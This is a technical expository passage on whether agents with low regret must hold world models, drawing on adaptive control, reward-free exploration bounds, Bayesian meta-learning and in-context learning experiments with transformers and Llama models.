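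Q-learning's code, like the majority-vote learner's, can't contain a model of any one environment, but the table it produces does contain some information about the environment. Suppose the robot is in cell 3, pressing "right" earns no immediate reward, and cells 2, 3 and 4 are worth 4, 6 and 8 points from the next step on. An entry of 7.6 for "right" is correct if the press leads to cell 4 with probability 0.9 and to cell 2 with probability 0.1, but also if it leads to cell 4 with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. The entry is an average over next states, and one average can't determine a probability for each of five cells.

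If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, the entries for different steps supply more equations, so a perfectly accurate table could determine more of the probabilities. But low regret doesn't require an accurate table, because the entry for a bad action only has to stay below the entry for the best one.

### Controllers that search instead of identifying

Control engineers make a similar distinction. An indirect adaptive controller estimates a model of the system and solves a design equation to find its own settings, while a direct one adjusts its settings without this intermediate step. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) describes the direct method as very appealing but usable only for a limited range of systems and control strategies. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) presents a proof that, in suitable noise-free systems, the output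 converges to its target from any initial parameter estimates. The designer has to know the system's delay and its order (roughly, how many past values its behaviour depends on). The proof does not guarantee that the parameter estimates become accurate.

One classic problem resembles the robot's crossed wires. A quantity x changes according to dx/dt = ax + bu, where u is the control input, and the controller doesn't know a or b, or even the sign of b. If it pushes in the wrong direction, x moves further from zero. *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback* (2025) recounts the solution that the mathematician Roger Nussbaum found in the 1980s:

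u = N(k)x, dk/dt = x², with, for example, N(k) = k sin √k.

The controller stores only k. While x is nonzero, k grows, and N(k) swings between positive and negative values of increasing size. Eventually the controller pushes hard enough in the right direction to bring x to zero, and k settles at a finite value. If a is positive, so that x would grow without control, the sign of the final N(k) reveals the sign of b. However, the final N(k) is not enough to determine the values of a and b.

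*Adaptive Stabilization of General, Multivariable, Continuous- or Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (Mårtensson, 1985) proved a much more general result for linear systems with any number of inputs and outputs. The designer needs to know only a number l such that some fixed linear controller with l internal variables would stabilise the system. Any such controller can be written as a matrix of gains, and Mårtensson's regulator moves along a curve that comes arbitrarily close to every possible matrix. Its position on the curve depends on a single number, which grows with the squared size of the inputs and outputs.

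The proof works because any matrix close enough to a stabilising one also stabilises the system. The curve therefore passes through stabilising matrices infinitely often, for stretches of at least some minimum length. The regulator's movement along the curve also becomes less sensitive to the growing number, so it eventually stays in one of these stretches long enough for the system to settle, and the search ends there. The regulator never estimates how the system works. Mårtensson also showed how to search over l if the designer doesn't know it.

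He called the regulator "absolutely useless for every practical purpose" and valued it only as an existence proof. Fu and Barmish (1986), in *Adaptive Stabilization of Linear Systems Via Switching Control*, simulated a regulator of this type on a one-variable system that started at 1, and the output peaked at 300,000. Stabilisation is a weak requirement because it limits only where the system ends up, not how badly it performs on the way, so a learner can satisfy it with enormous regret.

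Fu and Barmish made the search safer by assuming more. If the designer knows a bounded set that contains every possible system, and a limit on their order, then a finite list of controllers can cover the set. The switching controller works through the list until one controller reduces the output fast enough. The only information about the system it has to store is its place in the list, because the designer already used knowledge of the possible systems to write the list.

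An agent can also avoid a long search by first learning a little about the system. *Fast identification and stabilization of unknown linear systems* (2022) describes Mårtensson's regulator as neither fast nor simple, and proposes an algorithm that stabilises a system in the minimum number of time steps. The algorithm identifies only the part of the dynamics needed for stabilisation. A partial model can therefore help an agent stabilise a system quickly, even when the agent could eventually do so without one.

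### Learners that build a model as they go

By contrast, the agent in Liu, Fu and colleagues' *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) learns only a model. After each step, it updates the model, which predicts the change in state from the current state and action. To choose an action, the agent simulates many sequences of actions in the model and scores them with the current reward function. It then executes the first action of the highest-scoring sequence and plans again.

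The paper proves a regret bound of order √(K²D log T), where D is the number of features in the model and K is the number active for any one input. Regret here compares the model's total squared prediction error over T steps with that of the best fixed model of the same form, chosen with hindsight. Low prediction regret doesn't by itself imply low regret on a task. The data come from wherever the agent has been, so its model may predict well along a familiar route and badly elsewhere. According to Liu and colleagues, one of the theorem's assumptions holds in practice if the agent explores points near those it has already observed.

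They measured task performance separately, with a simulated robot arm that learned six tasks in sequence, such as opening a door and pressing a button. All six tasks shared the same physics. The table gives the average success rate across the six tasks at the end of training, and the average shortfall from perfect success on the current task during training.

| Agent | Final success, all tasks | Regret during training |
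|---|---|---|
| Model-free, trained only on current task | 0.7% | 67.7% |
| Model-free, keeps all past data | 41.5% | 77.6% |
| Neural-network model, trained only on current task | 24.9% | 37.7% |
| Neural-network model, keeps all past data | 73.1% | 31.0% |
| Online model | 72.9% | 27.6% |

The agents that planned with a model had less than half the regret of the model-free agents that kept all past data. This is probably because a model of the arm and its surroundings remains useful when the task changes, while a value table or policy has to change with the reward. The planners also benefited from being able to apply the reward function to imagined outcomes, and the experiment tested only one basic model-free algorithm. The result is good evidence that a model saves time when goals change, but it doesn't show that an agent must have one to achieve low regret.

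### How much a policy for one reward reveals

Without a model, Q-learning and adaptive control succeed at one reward or one control target at a time. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much information about the environment this kind of success requires. They consider every environment with n states and m actions, and initially treat all transition probabilities as equally likely. An investigator then learns which policy is optimal for some reward. The policy assigns one fixed action to each state, so there are m<sup>n</sup> candidates.

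The proof uses a symmetry between actions. For any two policies, we can swap the effects of the actions they choose in each state where they differ. This turns every environment where the first policy is optimal into one where the second is, without changing the volume of the set. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of the environments. Almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy, so learning which one it is narrows the possibilities by a factor of m<sup>n</sup>, which is n log<sub>2</sub> m bits of information.

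For the robot, this comes to five bits, one for each cell. A general transition table for the same track has nm(n − 1) = 40 free probabilities, and storing each to the nearest hundredth takes about seven bits, or 280 bits in all. The gap is wider in larger environments. With 100 states and 4 actions, the optimal policy takes 200 bits, and the table has 39,600 free probabilities.

The result holds for any reward that varies between states, whether the agent maximises discounted, finite-horizon or time-averaged reward. But the policy must be exactly optimal and have no memory, and the prior must not change when the actions are relabelled within individual states. A more informative prior changes the calculation. For example, an investigator who already knows what normal and crossed wiring do, and that they are equally likely, learns only one bit from the optimal policy.

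### Changing the goal after learning stops

A goal-switch test distinguishes an agent that has a model from one that has only learned a good routine. After the agent adapts to one goal, the tester freezes its memory, gives it another goal in the same environment, and scores it from its first action without further learning. The Q-learning robot fails this test because its table still sends it to cell 5 when the charger is in cell 1.

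Using the same table more cleverly wouldn't always help. The entry of 7.6 was compatible with either a 10% chance of landing in cell 2 or no chance. Suppose the new goal gives 10 points for landing in cell 4, subtracts 100 for landing in cell 2, and gives 0 for declining to press. Pressing "right" then has an expected score of −1 in the first case and 8 in the second. The robot should decline in the first case and press in the second, but it can't tell from the entry which case it is in.

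An agent that passes the test for every possible reward must have kept this kind of information. Suppose each episode starts in cell 3, and the robot has a third button, "stop", that ends the episode. An investigator offers one point for landing in cell 4 and λ points for stopping, fines the robot a point for pressing "left", and repeats the offer with different values of λ. The value of λ at which the robot switches from "right" to "stop" gives an estimate of the probability that "right" leads to cell 4, as with Nayebi's lotteries. If the robot is deterministic and its regret is at most ε, the estimate is accurate to within ε. The offers contain no information about the track, so the robot must have had that information when its memory froze. The investigator can repeat this for every cell and button, using ordinary rewards instead of sequences of sub-goals.

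The agent's model can still lack two kinds of information. It can lack information about states the agent can hardly ever reach, because the agent's behaviour there has almost no effect on its regret. It can also lack information about what actions do when they all have the same effect. If there were no "stop" button, and "left" and "right" moved the robot at random in exactly the same way, the agent could act optimally for every reward without knowing where its presses led. The test therefore requires a model only of the parts of the environment that the agent can reach and where its choices make a difference.

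*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies how much data an agent needs to pass such a test. The agent explores without any reward, then must find a near-optimal policy for any reward it is given, without further interaction. The paper's algorithm learns policies that reach every state the agent can reach with non-negligible probability, and uses them to collect data. It then estimates the transition probabilities and uses them to plan for each reward. Coming within ε of optimal takes on the order of SAH²/ε² episodes for one reward known in advance, and at least on the order of S²AH²/ε² for arbitrary later rewards. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proves a lower bound of order S²AH³/ε² for environments whose transition probabilities can vary from step to step, which matches the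 best known algorithms up to logarithmic factors.

Intuitively, the extra factor of S arises because an agent facing arbitrary rewards needs the probability of each of the S next states for every state and action. With one reward, it needs only a single average for each state and action, like the 7.6 in the robot's table. The lower bounds concern how much data the agent must collect, not what it must store, but they are consistent with the argument from the "stop" button.

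Whether the goals are restricted matters more than how many there are. Ridel and Cohen show that the factor of S disappears if the reward comes from a reasonably small class fixed in advance. *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that optimistic Q-learning can explore with every reward set to zero and still collect enough data for many later tasks. The data requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of tasks, so preparing for a million tasks adds about 14 to a factor in the bound. If the agent knows the list of goals before its memory freezes, it can store a policy for each one and discard everything else. Each policy holds at most five bits, so the robot would need to store dozens of them before they could determine its whole transition table to the nearest hundredth.

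If the agent doesn't know the list, it has to keep its data. A log of transitions is a world model in the relevant sense when it is long enough for predicting what follows each action, even if the agent never turns it into a table of probabilities. An agent with "model-free" code can therefore have a world model in its memory.

| Goals | Further learning allowed | Further learning forbidden |
|---|---|---|
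| One | No model forced. The agent can learn by trial and error | No model forced. A stored policy is enough |
| A short list, known before memory freezes | No model forced. The agent can learn a policy for each goal | No model forced. One stored policy per goal is enough |
| Any goal, revealed after the agent has explored | No model forced if the agent has time to learn again, but a model can save a great deal of data | Approximate model forced, for what the agent can reach and influence |

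"Allowed" in the table means mistakes during the new round of learning don't violate the regret bound. If the bound counts the first action after the switch, as it does in the many-goals theorem, being allowed to learn afterward doesn't affect that action.

An investigator could run the test on a language-model agent by using copies of its saved context, as in the extraction procedure. Suppose the agent has just fixed one bug in an unfamiliar code repository, and the copies receive different tasks there. If the agent kept only the commands that fixed the bug, the copies would probably do badly. If the copies did well, the investigator would still have to repeat the test without the saved context, because the agent's weights might already contain enough knowledge of similar repositories for it to choose good first commands.

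## Does training across many environments move the model into the learning procedure?

An agent trained on thousands of code repositories probably knows that tests usually sit in a folder called "tests". This is knowledge of a class of environments. Knowing what the tests in a new repository check is knowledge of one environment, and the agent can get it only from that repository. Class knowledge reduces the evidence the agent needs to build an accurate model of a new environment in that class.

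Suppose three robots predict whether pressing "right" in cell 3 will take them to cell 4. They see the same evidence but assume different things about the tracks they might be on.

| What the robot assumes | Probability of cell 4 before any press | After one press that reached cell 4 | After 18 such results in 20 presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A press could lead to any of the five cells, with unknown odds | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
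| A press moves it one cell left or right, with unknown odds | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| A press follows the wiring 90% of the time, and half of all days are crossed | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

After one press, the robot that knows about the wiring also has a good idea of what both buttons do in every other cell. The other two robots have learned nothing about any other cell or button.

### One policy for a whole class

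The Bayesian theory of decision-making describes how an agent with class knowledge should act. The agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each environment it might be in, and updates these probabilities as its history grows. *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) describes the usual method for unknown transition probabilities. For every action in every state, the agent counts how often each outcome has occurred. The starting counts express the prior, and each observed transition adds one to a count. (The first robot in the table starts with a count of one for each of the five cells.)

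Adding these counts to the state gives a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, in which an action changes both the agent's position and what it knows. This is a version of the larger environment with a hidden part, discussed earlier in connection with memory. Since the history determines the counts, the best policy for this process is a single fixed history rule, which is optimal on average over the prior.

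A Bayes-optimal policy explores exactly as much as is worthwhile. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing car on a track of unknown slipperiness. A Bayes-optimal driver brakes a few times at first to find out how slippery the track is, even though this slows the first run. An agent that already knew the track would not need to do this. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) notes that a Bayes-adaptive policy can never be expected to outperform the optimal policy of an agent that already knows the environment, but can match it, for example when the prior contains only the true environment.

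### Low regret on average, high regret on some days

The world-model theorems require a regret bound that holds in every environment in a set, whereas a Bayes-adaptive policy minimises average regret under its prior. Its regret in a single environment can be much higher than that average. For example, the original robot has a reliable motor and loses a point per press. If only 1% of days are crossed, its best policy is to press "right" first and switch buttons if that goes wrong. The average regret of this policy is 0.02, but its regret on a crossed day is two.

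An agent can have low average regret without being able to adapt. If the day ends after ten presses, a robot that always presses "right" has a regret of eight on crossed days but an average regret of only 0.08.

In general, if average regret is r, regret in an environment with prior probability p is at most r/p. With two equally likely kinds of day, regret on each is at most 2r, so the average is a fairly good guide to both. With a million equally likely environments, the average barely limits the regret in any one of them, but it does limit how many can have high regret. For example, no more than a tenth of them can have regret above 10r.

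### What meta-training optimises

Few designers could write down a prior over code repositories, let alone update it exactly. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why meta-training can do both jobs. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Draw an environment at random from the training distribution, without telling the network which one it is.
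2. Reset the network's memory to the same starting state.
3. Have the network predict each observation from its memory and the previous observation.
4. Penalise it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, and adjust the weights to reduce the total penalty.

The network isn't told which environment it is in, so its best prediction is the average of the predictions for all of them, weighted by each environment's posterior probability given the history. A network that reaches the minimum penalty therefore makes the same predictions as Bayesian inference with the training distribution as the prior. It doesn't have to apply Bayes' rule explicitly, and its weights stay fixed while it adapts.

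The simplest example from Ortega and colleagues is a coin of unknown bias. If training draws every bias with equal probability, the ideal prediction after h heads in t tosses is (h + 1)/(t + 2), the same rule that the second robot in the table uses. The network has to hold the two counts in its memory and the rule that turns them into a prediction in its weights. They trained a network with 20 memory cells on sequences of ten tosses. Its internal states formed a lattice very similar to the theoretical one, in which each point stands for a number of heads and a number of tails.

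An exact Bayesian's predictions have a guarantee in each environment that its regret lacks. Their total penalty is at most log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) bits more than that of a predictor that knows the environment, where p is the environment's prior probability. If crossed days have a probability of 1%, the extra penalty on one is at most 6.6 bits, however long the day lasts. But only about 1% of a network's training episodes would be crossed days, so the network may approximate the exact Bayesian poorly on them. And even if the total penalty is small, an agent's first mistake may be irreversible.

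Training a network to act is harder because nobody can supply the right actions in advance. Ortega and colleagues describe two methods. The first trains the network to imitate experts who each know their environment. This produces Thompson sampling, in which the agent in effect draws an environment from its posterior and acts as though it were the real one. On the track with 1% crossed days, a robot trained this way presses "left" first on 1% of all days, and its average regret is about 0.04, twice the minimum. The second method trains the network on reward and aims for the Bayes-optimal policy.

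The argument assumes that the network can represent the ideal strategy, that training finds it, and that the environment belongs to the training class. Even if all three hold, the conclusion is only that the network behaves *as if* it had a probabilistic model.

### Looking inside meta-trained agents

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the resemblance extends beyond behaviour to internal computation. The researchers meta-trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Episodes lasted 20 steps, and the researchers could calculate the Bayes-optimal solution to every task. The trained networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from the optimal ones.

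To compare the internal states, they gave the network and the Bayes-optimal agent the same history, then trained a second network to translate the states of one into the states of the other. They measured how accurate the translation was, and how much an agent's output changed when it continued from the translated state instead of its own. If the translation is accurate and the output changes little in both directions, the two systems are carrying out equivalent computations.

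Translating from the trained networks to the Bayes-optimal agents worked well, but translating in the other direction often changed the outputs noticeably. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the networks retain irrelevant details. For example, a Bayes-optimal predictor of coin tosses is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but a network may be in two different states. No translation can recover the order of the tosses from the Bayes-optimal predictor's state, because that state doesn't record it.

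On the bandit tasks, the researchers could translate the states of *untrained* networks into Bayes-optimal states about as accurately as those of trained networks. A large random network tends to react differently to every history, so its state preserves the history in scrambled form, and a good enough translator can work out the counts from it. Accurate decoding therefore shows that the evidence is in the agent's memory, but not that the agent has used it. Trained networks differ from untrained ones in their outputs.

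*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) extended this test to six classes of task, some with hidden states that change during the episode. It compared a standard agent, trained only on reward, with one whose memory learned to predict the next observation and reward. Both came close to the Bayes-optimal return on most tasks, but the standard agent's internal states were consistently further from the Bayes-optimal ones than the predictive agent's. An agent could therefore earn near-optimal reward without storing its beliefs in the ideal form.

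The standard agent's behaviour also fell short on the hardest tasks. One of these tasks had ten ordinary arms, one paying 5 and the others 1, and an eleventh "oracle" arm whose small payout revealed which arm paid 5. Compared with knowing the answer from the start, searching at random loses 18 points on average, while consulting the oracle loses about 4.5. The standard agent learned to consult the oracle but didn't use the answer consistently. The theory describes the result of successful training, but training may not succeed on tasks that require deliberate information-gathering.

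The predictive agent also performed better under a change that training had not covered. In a task where agents give up some reward to listen for a tiger that moves between two doors, Kuo and colleagues trained both agents with hearing that was right 70% of the time and tested them at 80%. The predictive agent scored −15.9, which was close to optimal, and the standard agent scored −25.6.

### When the weights cannot store the answer

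These tasks are small enough that a network might learn something close to a lookup table from histories to responses. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) ruled this out by using a very large class of tasks. In one experiment, each sequence comes from a new one-to-one pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. There are about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> such pairings, and training used 100,000 of them. After ten pairs, the Bayesian prediction for a new input gives each of the ten unused outputs a probability of 10%. A small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) learned to match this prediction almost exactly, with an average total variation distance of 0.027 from the true posterior.

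Here the weights contain the rule that no two inputs share an output. As with the voting learner, all of the system's information about the current environment is in the context.

In another of their tasks, each sequence opens with the transition and observation probabilities of a new environment, and the network has to keep track of a hidden state. The world model is then in the context from the start, and the weights supply a general procedure for using it. Transformers did this almost perfectly, but the older type of recurrent network used by Mikulik and colleagues did not. Whether training can produce the ideal learner therefore depends on the architecture as well as the class.

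Agarwal and colleagues limit their claim to what the network computes on tasks of this kind, where it can absorb evidence one item at a time, and explicitly exclude general model selection. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) describes inferring which class a task comes from as qualitatively harder, because the network must average over all possible parameters of each class. Some support also comes from less tidy problems. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), Reuter and colleagues found that suitably trained transformers often matched or approached standard Bayesian methods on synthetic and real data, and often stayed close to them when the test data differed from the training data.

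### Which prior does the network learn?

A finite training set is compatible with at least two priors. Suppose a network trains on draws from 50 urns, each with its own mixture of coloured balls. It could learn a prior over only those 50 urns, and use draws from the next urn to infer which one it is. Or it could learn a prior over all possible mixtures, and use the draws to estimate the next urn's mixture. Both strategies are Bayesian, but only the second can adapt fully to an urn with a new mixture.

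Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found that transformers moved between these strategies in three settings, including this urn task. With a fixed amount of training, adding more tasks moved the network from the memorised set to the general class. With an intermediate number of tasks, longer training moved it back to the memorised set. They argue that memorising fits the training data better but becomes more complicated as the number of tasks grows, so a network starts with the simpler general solution and switches to memorising only if training lasts long enough.

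*Context and Diversity Matter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar distinction to world models. In *environment recognition*, the weights store a model of each training environment, and the context only identifies which one applies. The prediction is an average of the stored models, weighted by how well each fits the context. In *environment learning*, the network builds its predictions directly from the transitions in the context. In the simplest case, it looks up what followed the same action in the same state earlier in the context.

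They derive an upper limit on the prediction error of each mechanism in a new environment, measured by total variation distance. Let T be the number of steps in the context and E the number of training environments. For recognition, the error is at most

min[α(E − 1)/(3√T), D] + M,

where D is the largest difference between any two training environments, and M is the difference between the new environment and the closest stored model. The factor α is at least 1, and is larger when environments differ in only a few situations. For learning, the error is at most

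√(2|O||S||A| log(4|O|/ξ)) / √T,

where |O|, |S| and |A| are the numbers of observations, states and actions, and ξ is the probability that the limit fails. This limit also requires a minimum context length, and both assume that the context covers all states and actions evenly.

For a robot that has trained on normal and crossed days, E is 2, α is about 1 and M is zero. Recognition brings the error down to 0.1 after about 11 steps. Learning the same track from scratch is guaranteed to reach that error, with 95% confidence, only after about 60,000 steps. If the motor wears out and a press follows the wiring only 60% of the time, a robot that relies on recognition keeps an error of 0.3 however long it watches. This is because the figure in its closest stored model is 90%. Learning is guaranteed to do better after about 6,700 steps, and would usually need only a few hundred.

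Wang and colleagues assume that training favours the mechanism with the lower error, so they compare the limits to predict which one will emerge. More training environments raise the limit for recognition, more complex environments raise the limit for learning, and a longer context lowers both. For environments as simple as the robot's track, the limits cross at about 75 training environments. This number is unreliable because the limit for recognition is very loose. Its proof sums the worst-case chances of every possible confusion, but the chance of confusing two clearly different environments falls exponentially with T. Recognition could therefore remain the faster mechanism for much larger sets of training environments.

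### Cart-poles and mazes

Wang and colleagues tested the qualitative predictions on the cart-pole task, in which a cart has to balance a pole. They varied gravity, the masses of the cart and the pole, and the pole's length, then trained networks to predict the next state using data from 1, 4, 16 or about 8,000 versions of the task. Each training set had 25.6 million steps.

The network trained on four versions predicted well in those four and much worse in new ones, as expected if it was recognizing environments from training. Its errors on 130 new versions were close to those it would have made by using the best-matching of its four training environments. With more training environments, the errors fell below that level, so the network must have been doing more than selecting a stored model. The network trained on 8,000 versions from the full range did best on new versions, but it needed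 more than ten steps of context to overtake the one trained on four. Variety mattered too, since 8,000 versions from a narrow range were about as useful as 16 from the full range. An early copy of the four-version network did better on new versions than the fully trained one, which agrees with what Wurgaft and colleagues found about long training.

The navigation experiment used images from randomly generated mazes. Each training set had 320 million frames, from either 32,000 or 128 mazes, in walks of either 10,000 or 100 frames. The table shows, in decibels, how well the networks predicted the next image. Higher is better, and an increase of three decibels halves the squared error.

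| Training data | Familiar mazes, 10,000 frames of context | New mazes, 1 frame | New mazes, 100 frames | New mazes, 10,000 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 mazes, long walks | 25.05 | 16.37 | 23.17 | 24.65 |
| 128 mazes, long walks | 26.00 | 17.54 | 20.96 | 21.52 |
| 32,000 mazes, short walks | 20.48 | 18.45 | 19.63 | 20.31 |
| 128 mazes, short walks | 21.77 | 18.01 | 19.00 | 19.63 |

With long walks, the network trained on 32,000 mazes did almost as well in new mazes as in familiar ones, while the one trained on 128 was 4.5 decibels worse in new mazes. But with only one frame of context, the network trained on more mazes did worse than the other in new mazes, because it had learned to rely on evidence it didn't yet have. Networks trained on short walks improved much less with context, even when trained on 32,000 mazes.

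Wang and colleagues also shuffled 20% or 50% of the observations in the context. This harmed the network trained on 32,000 mazes more than the one trained on 128, which suggests that the 32,000-maze network got more of its information about the current maze from the context. But the 128-maze network still gained four decibels from context in new mazes, so the two mechanisms are probably ends of a range, and one network may use both.

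A learning procedure can also be limited to the amount of evidence it trained on. The researchers trained the 32,000-maze network further on 40,000 walks of 2,000 frames each through simulated houses. In new houses, its score rose to 25.4 decibels at 1,000 frames of context, then fell to 23.9 at 10,000.

All of these networks were trained directly on prediction, so some form of world model was the aim of training. They had no goals to pursue, and so no regret to measure. The experiments therefore show where a world model ends up when a network is trained to have one, but not whether low regret would have produced it.

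### How little data reveals prior knowledge

The voting learner did not need a prior model because it had plenty of samples. When samples are scarce, an investigator can use regret to measure how much information the learner started with.

Suppose a table assigns one of two labels to each of 100 equally likely inputs. In the new environment, a shift has either flipped every label or left them all unchanged, with equal probability. The learner receives n random labelled samples and must then label another random input. A correct label scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the informed optimum is 1.

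A learner that knows the table needs one sample. If the label matches the table, nothing has changed, and if it doesn't, the learner reverses all its answers. A learner that knows nothing about the table can only remember the labels it has seen. The chance that the test input is not among its samples is 0.99<sup>n</sup>, in which case it has to guess, so its expected regret is

½ × 0.99<sup>n</sup>.

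This falls below 0.05 at n = 230. A third learner might encode that the inputs form ten groups of ten, and that inputs in the same group always share a label, but not what the labels are. Its expected regret is ½ × 0.9<sup>n</sup>, which falls below 0.05 at n = 22.

| Labelled samples | Knows the table | Knows only the groups | Knows neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.495 |
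| 22 | 0 | 0.049 | 0.40 |
| 230 | 0 | Almost 0 | 0.0496 |

No algorithm can improve on the last column without information about the table, because averaged over all 2<sup>100</sup> possible tables, the label of an unseen input is a coin toss whatever the other labels are. If a learner does much better than this after a few samples, and the designer didn't choose an unusually simple table, the extra accuracy must come from something the learner already had. A learner that can choose which inputs to ask about needs fewer samples, but the gap remains. It needs 91 if it knows nothing, ten if it knows the groups, and still only one if it knows the table.

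This gives a data-budget criterion for agents that learn at test time. The evaluator calculates how much data a learner without prior knowledge would need to reach a given regret, then gives the agent far less. If the agent still achieves low regret, whether or not the labels have flipped, its learning procedure must contain most of the table. If the agent were given several hundred samples, the evaluator could infer almost nothing from the same regret about what it knew beforehand.

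### What can move, and what cannot

"The model has moved into the learning procedure" can mean that, after a short history, the learner acts correctly in parts of the environment the history doesn't cover. An investigator can test this without visiting the environment by giving the learner an invented history. If the investigator claims that input 1 has a certain label and asks about the other 99, a learner that has stored the table returns all 99 labels, either as they are in the table or all flipped. Similarly, the robot that has learned about the wiring would need only three invented presses of "right" that went left to reveal what both buttons do in all five cells on a crossed day. A learner without class knowledge would return only what the investigator put in.

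The larger the class of environments, the more information the history still has to supply. Picking out one of E equally likely environments takes log<sub>2</sub> E bits, which is one bit for the wiring, seven for 128 stored mazes, and 100 for a class that includes every possible table of labels. The learner contains almost the whole model when the class is narrow, and the context only selects the environment, but for a class as broad as the 20-item pairings, the learner contains a method for learning and the model is in the context.

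The claim is false for a learner that has to rely on environment learning, and for any environment that differs from everything in the class, like the track with the worn motor. It can also fail in a narrow class that the learner handles well. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues point out in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) that an agent's prior can be over value functions or policies instead of transition probabilities. A robot with a reliable motor and one permanent charger can adapt to both kinds of day with the rule "press right, and switch buttons if that goes wrong". Training across many days could put this rule into the robot's weights without giving it a transition table for either kind of day.

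Even where the claim is true, the learner has a model of every environment in the class but no information about which one it is in. The robot that knows about the wiring gets that information from its first press, so only the adapted agent has it.

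## Do language models form and use models of new environments in context?

A language model can have plenty of evidence about a new environment in its context and still be unable to act on it. Researchers can test separately whether the model's activations (the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text) come to reflect the environment, whether the model can use this information in a new task, and whether it gathers the right evidence. The results are most encouraging for activations and least encouraging for evidence-gathering, although many tests used models from 2025 or earlier.

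### A grid of unrelated words

Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then generated a sequence of words by a random walk on the grid, so each word was a neighbour of the one before. The language model Llama-3.1-8B read the sequence with its weights frozen and predicted the next word. It could learn which words were neighbours only from the sequence.

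They scored the model by the total probability it gave to valid neighbours of the current word. They also measured how closely its activations matched the grid, using the Dirichlet energy

E = Σ<sub>i,j</sub> A<sub>ij</sub> ‖h<sub>i</sub> − h<sub>j</sub>‖².

Here h<sub>i</sub> is the average activation for word i over the last 50 words of the walk, and A<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar activations. As the walk got longer, the energy fell, and a plot of the two directions in which the activations varied most came to look like the grid. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. Rings and hexagonal lattices gave similar results, as did several other Llama and Gemma models.

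The model kept the structure it already knew alongside the new one. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in a shuffled order, the usual order still dominated the two main directions of variation in the model's representations, and the shuffled order appeared in the next two. Even so, with enough context, the model predicted according to the shuffled ring.

Park and colleagues argue that the model first infers the structure and then uses it to make predictions. They compared its accuracy with that of a perfect copier, which gives a valid answer whenever the current word has appeared before, and found that the two curves did not match. This rules out perfect copying, but the model could still be copying imperfectly. By their formula, a perfect copier on a 16-word grid would reach 96% accuracy after about 50 words, whereas Llama needed about 1,000 words to reach 90% when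 another researcher repeated the experiment.

### A map or a by-product?

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler account. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. In an induction circuit, one kind of head copies information about each word to the position after it, and a second kind uses this to find what followed the current word earlier. If "bird" once followed "apple", the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. On a random walk, this prediction is always a valid next step.

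Arditi tested this by switching off heads in the same Llama model.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Grid visible in the activations? |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.90 | Yes |
| 32 random heads | About 0.85 | – |
| 32 strongest induction heads | About 0.40 | Yes |
| 32 strongest previous-word heads | About 0.30 | No |

In the third row, the grid remained even though accuracy fell by more than half, so the grid-like geometry is not enough for good predictions. It may be a by-product of the previous-word heads, which mix each word's activation with that of a neighbour. Arditi started with 16 random vectors, added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors, and found that this single step produced a recognisable grid. This result doesn't explain why the grid takes hundreds of words to appear in the real model. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025)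 gives a fuller theory, which traces the geometry to a general bias towards activations that vary smoothly across the graph.

There is also some evidence that the geometry affects predictions. Park and colleagues shifted a word's activation along its three main directions to match the average for another word on the grid. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the other word 68% of the time, compared with 17% without the shift. But the shift might only have made later layers treat the first word as the second, and an induction circuit could then have predicted the neighbour.

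Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tried to separate the two accounts by mixing walks from a grid and a ring. When the two graphs shared the same 16 words and contributed equally to the context, both were visible in separate sets of directions in the activations. The researchers then calculated the average difference between activations in grid and ring contexts, and added it to the activations in new ring contexts. This moved the model's predictions about 45% of the way towards the grid, whereas random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. The model therefore appears to hold a usable signal about which graph it is in.

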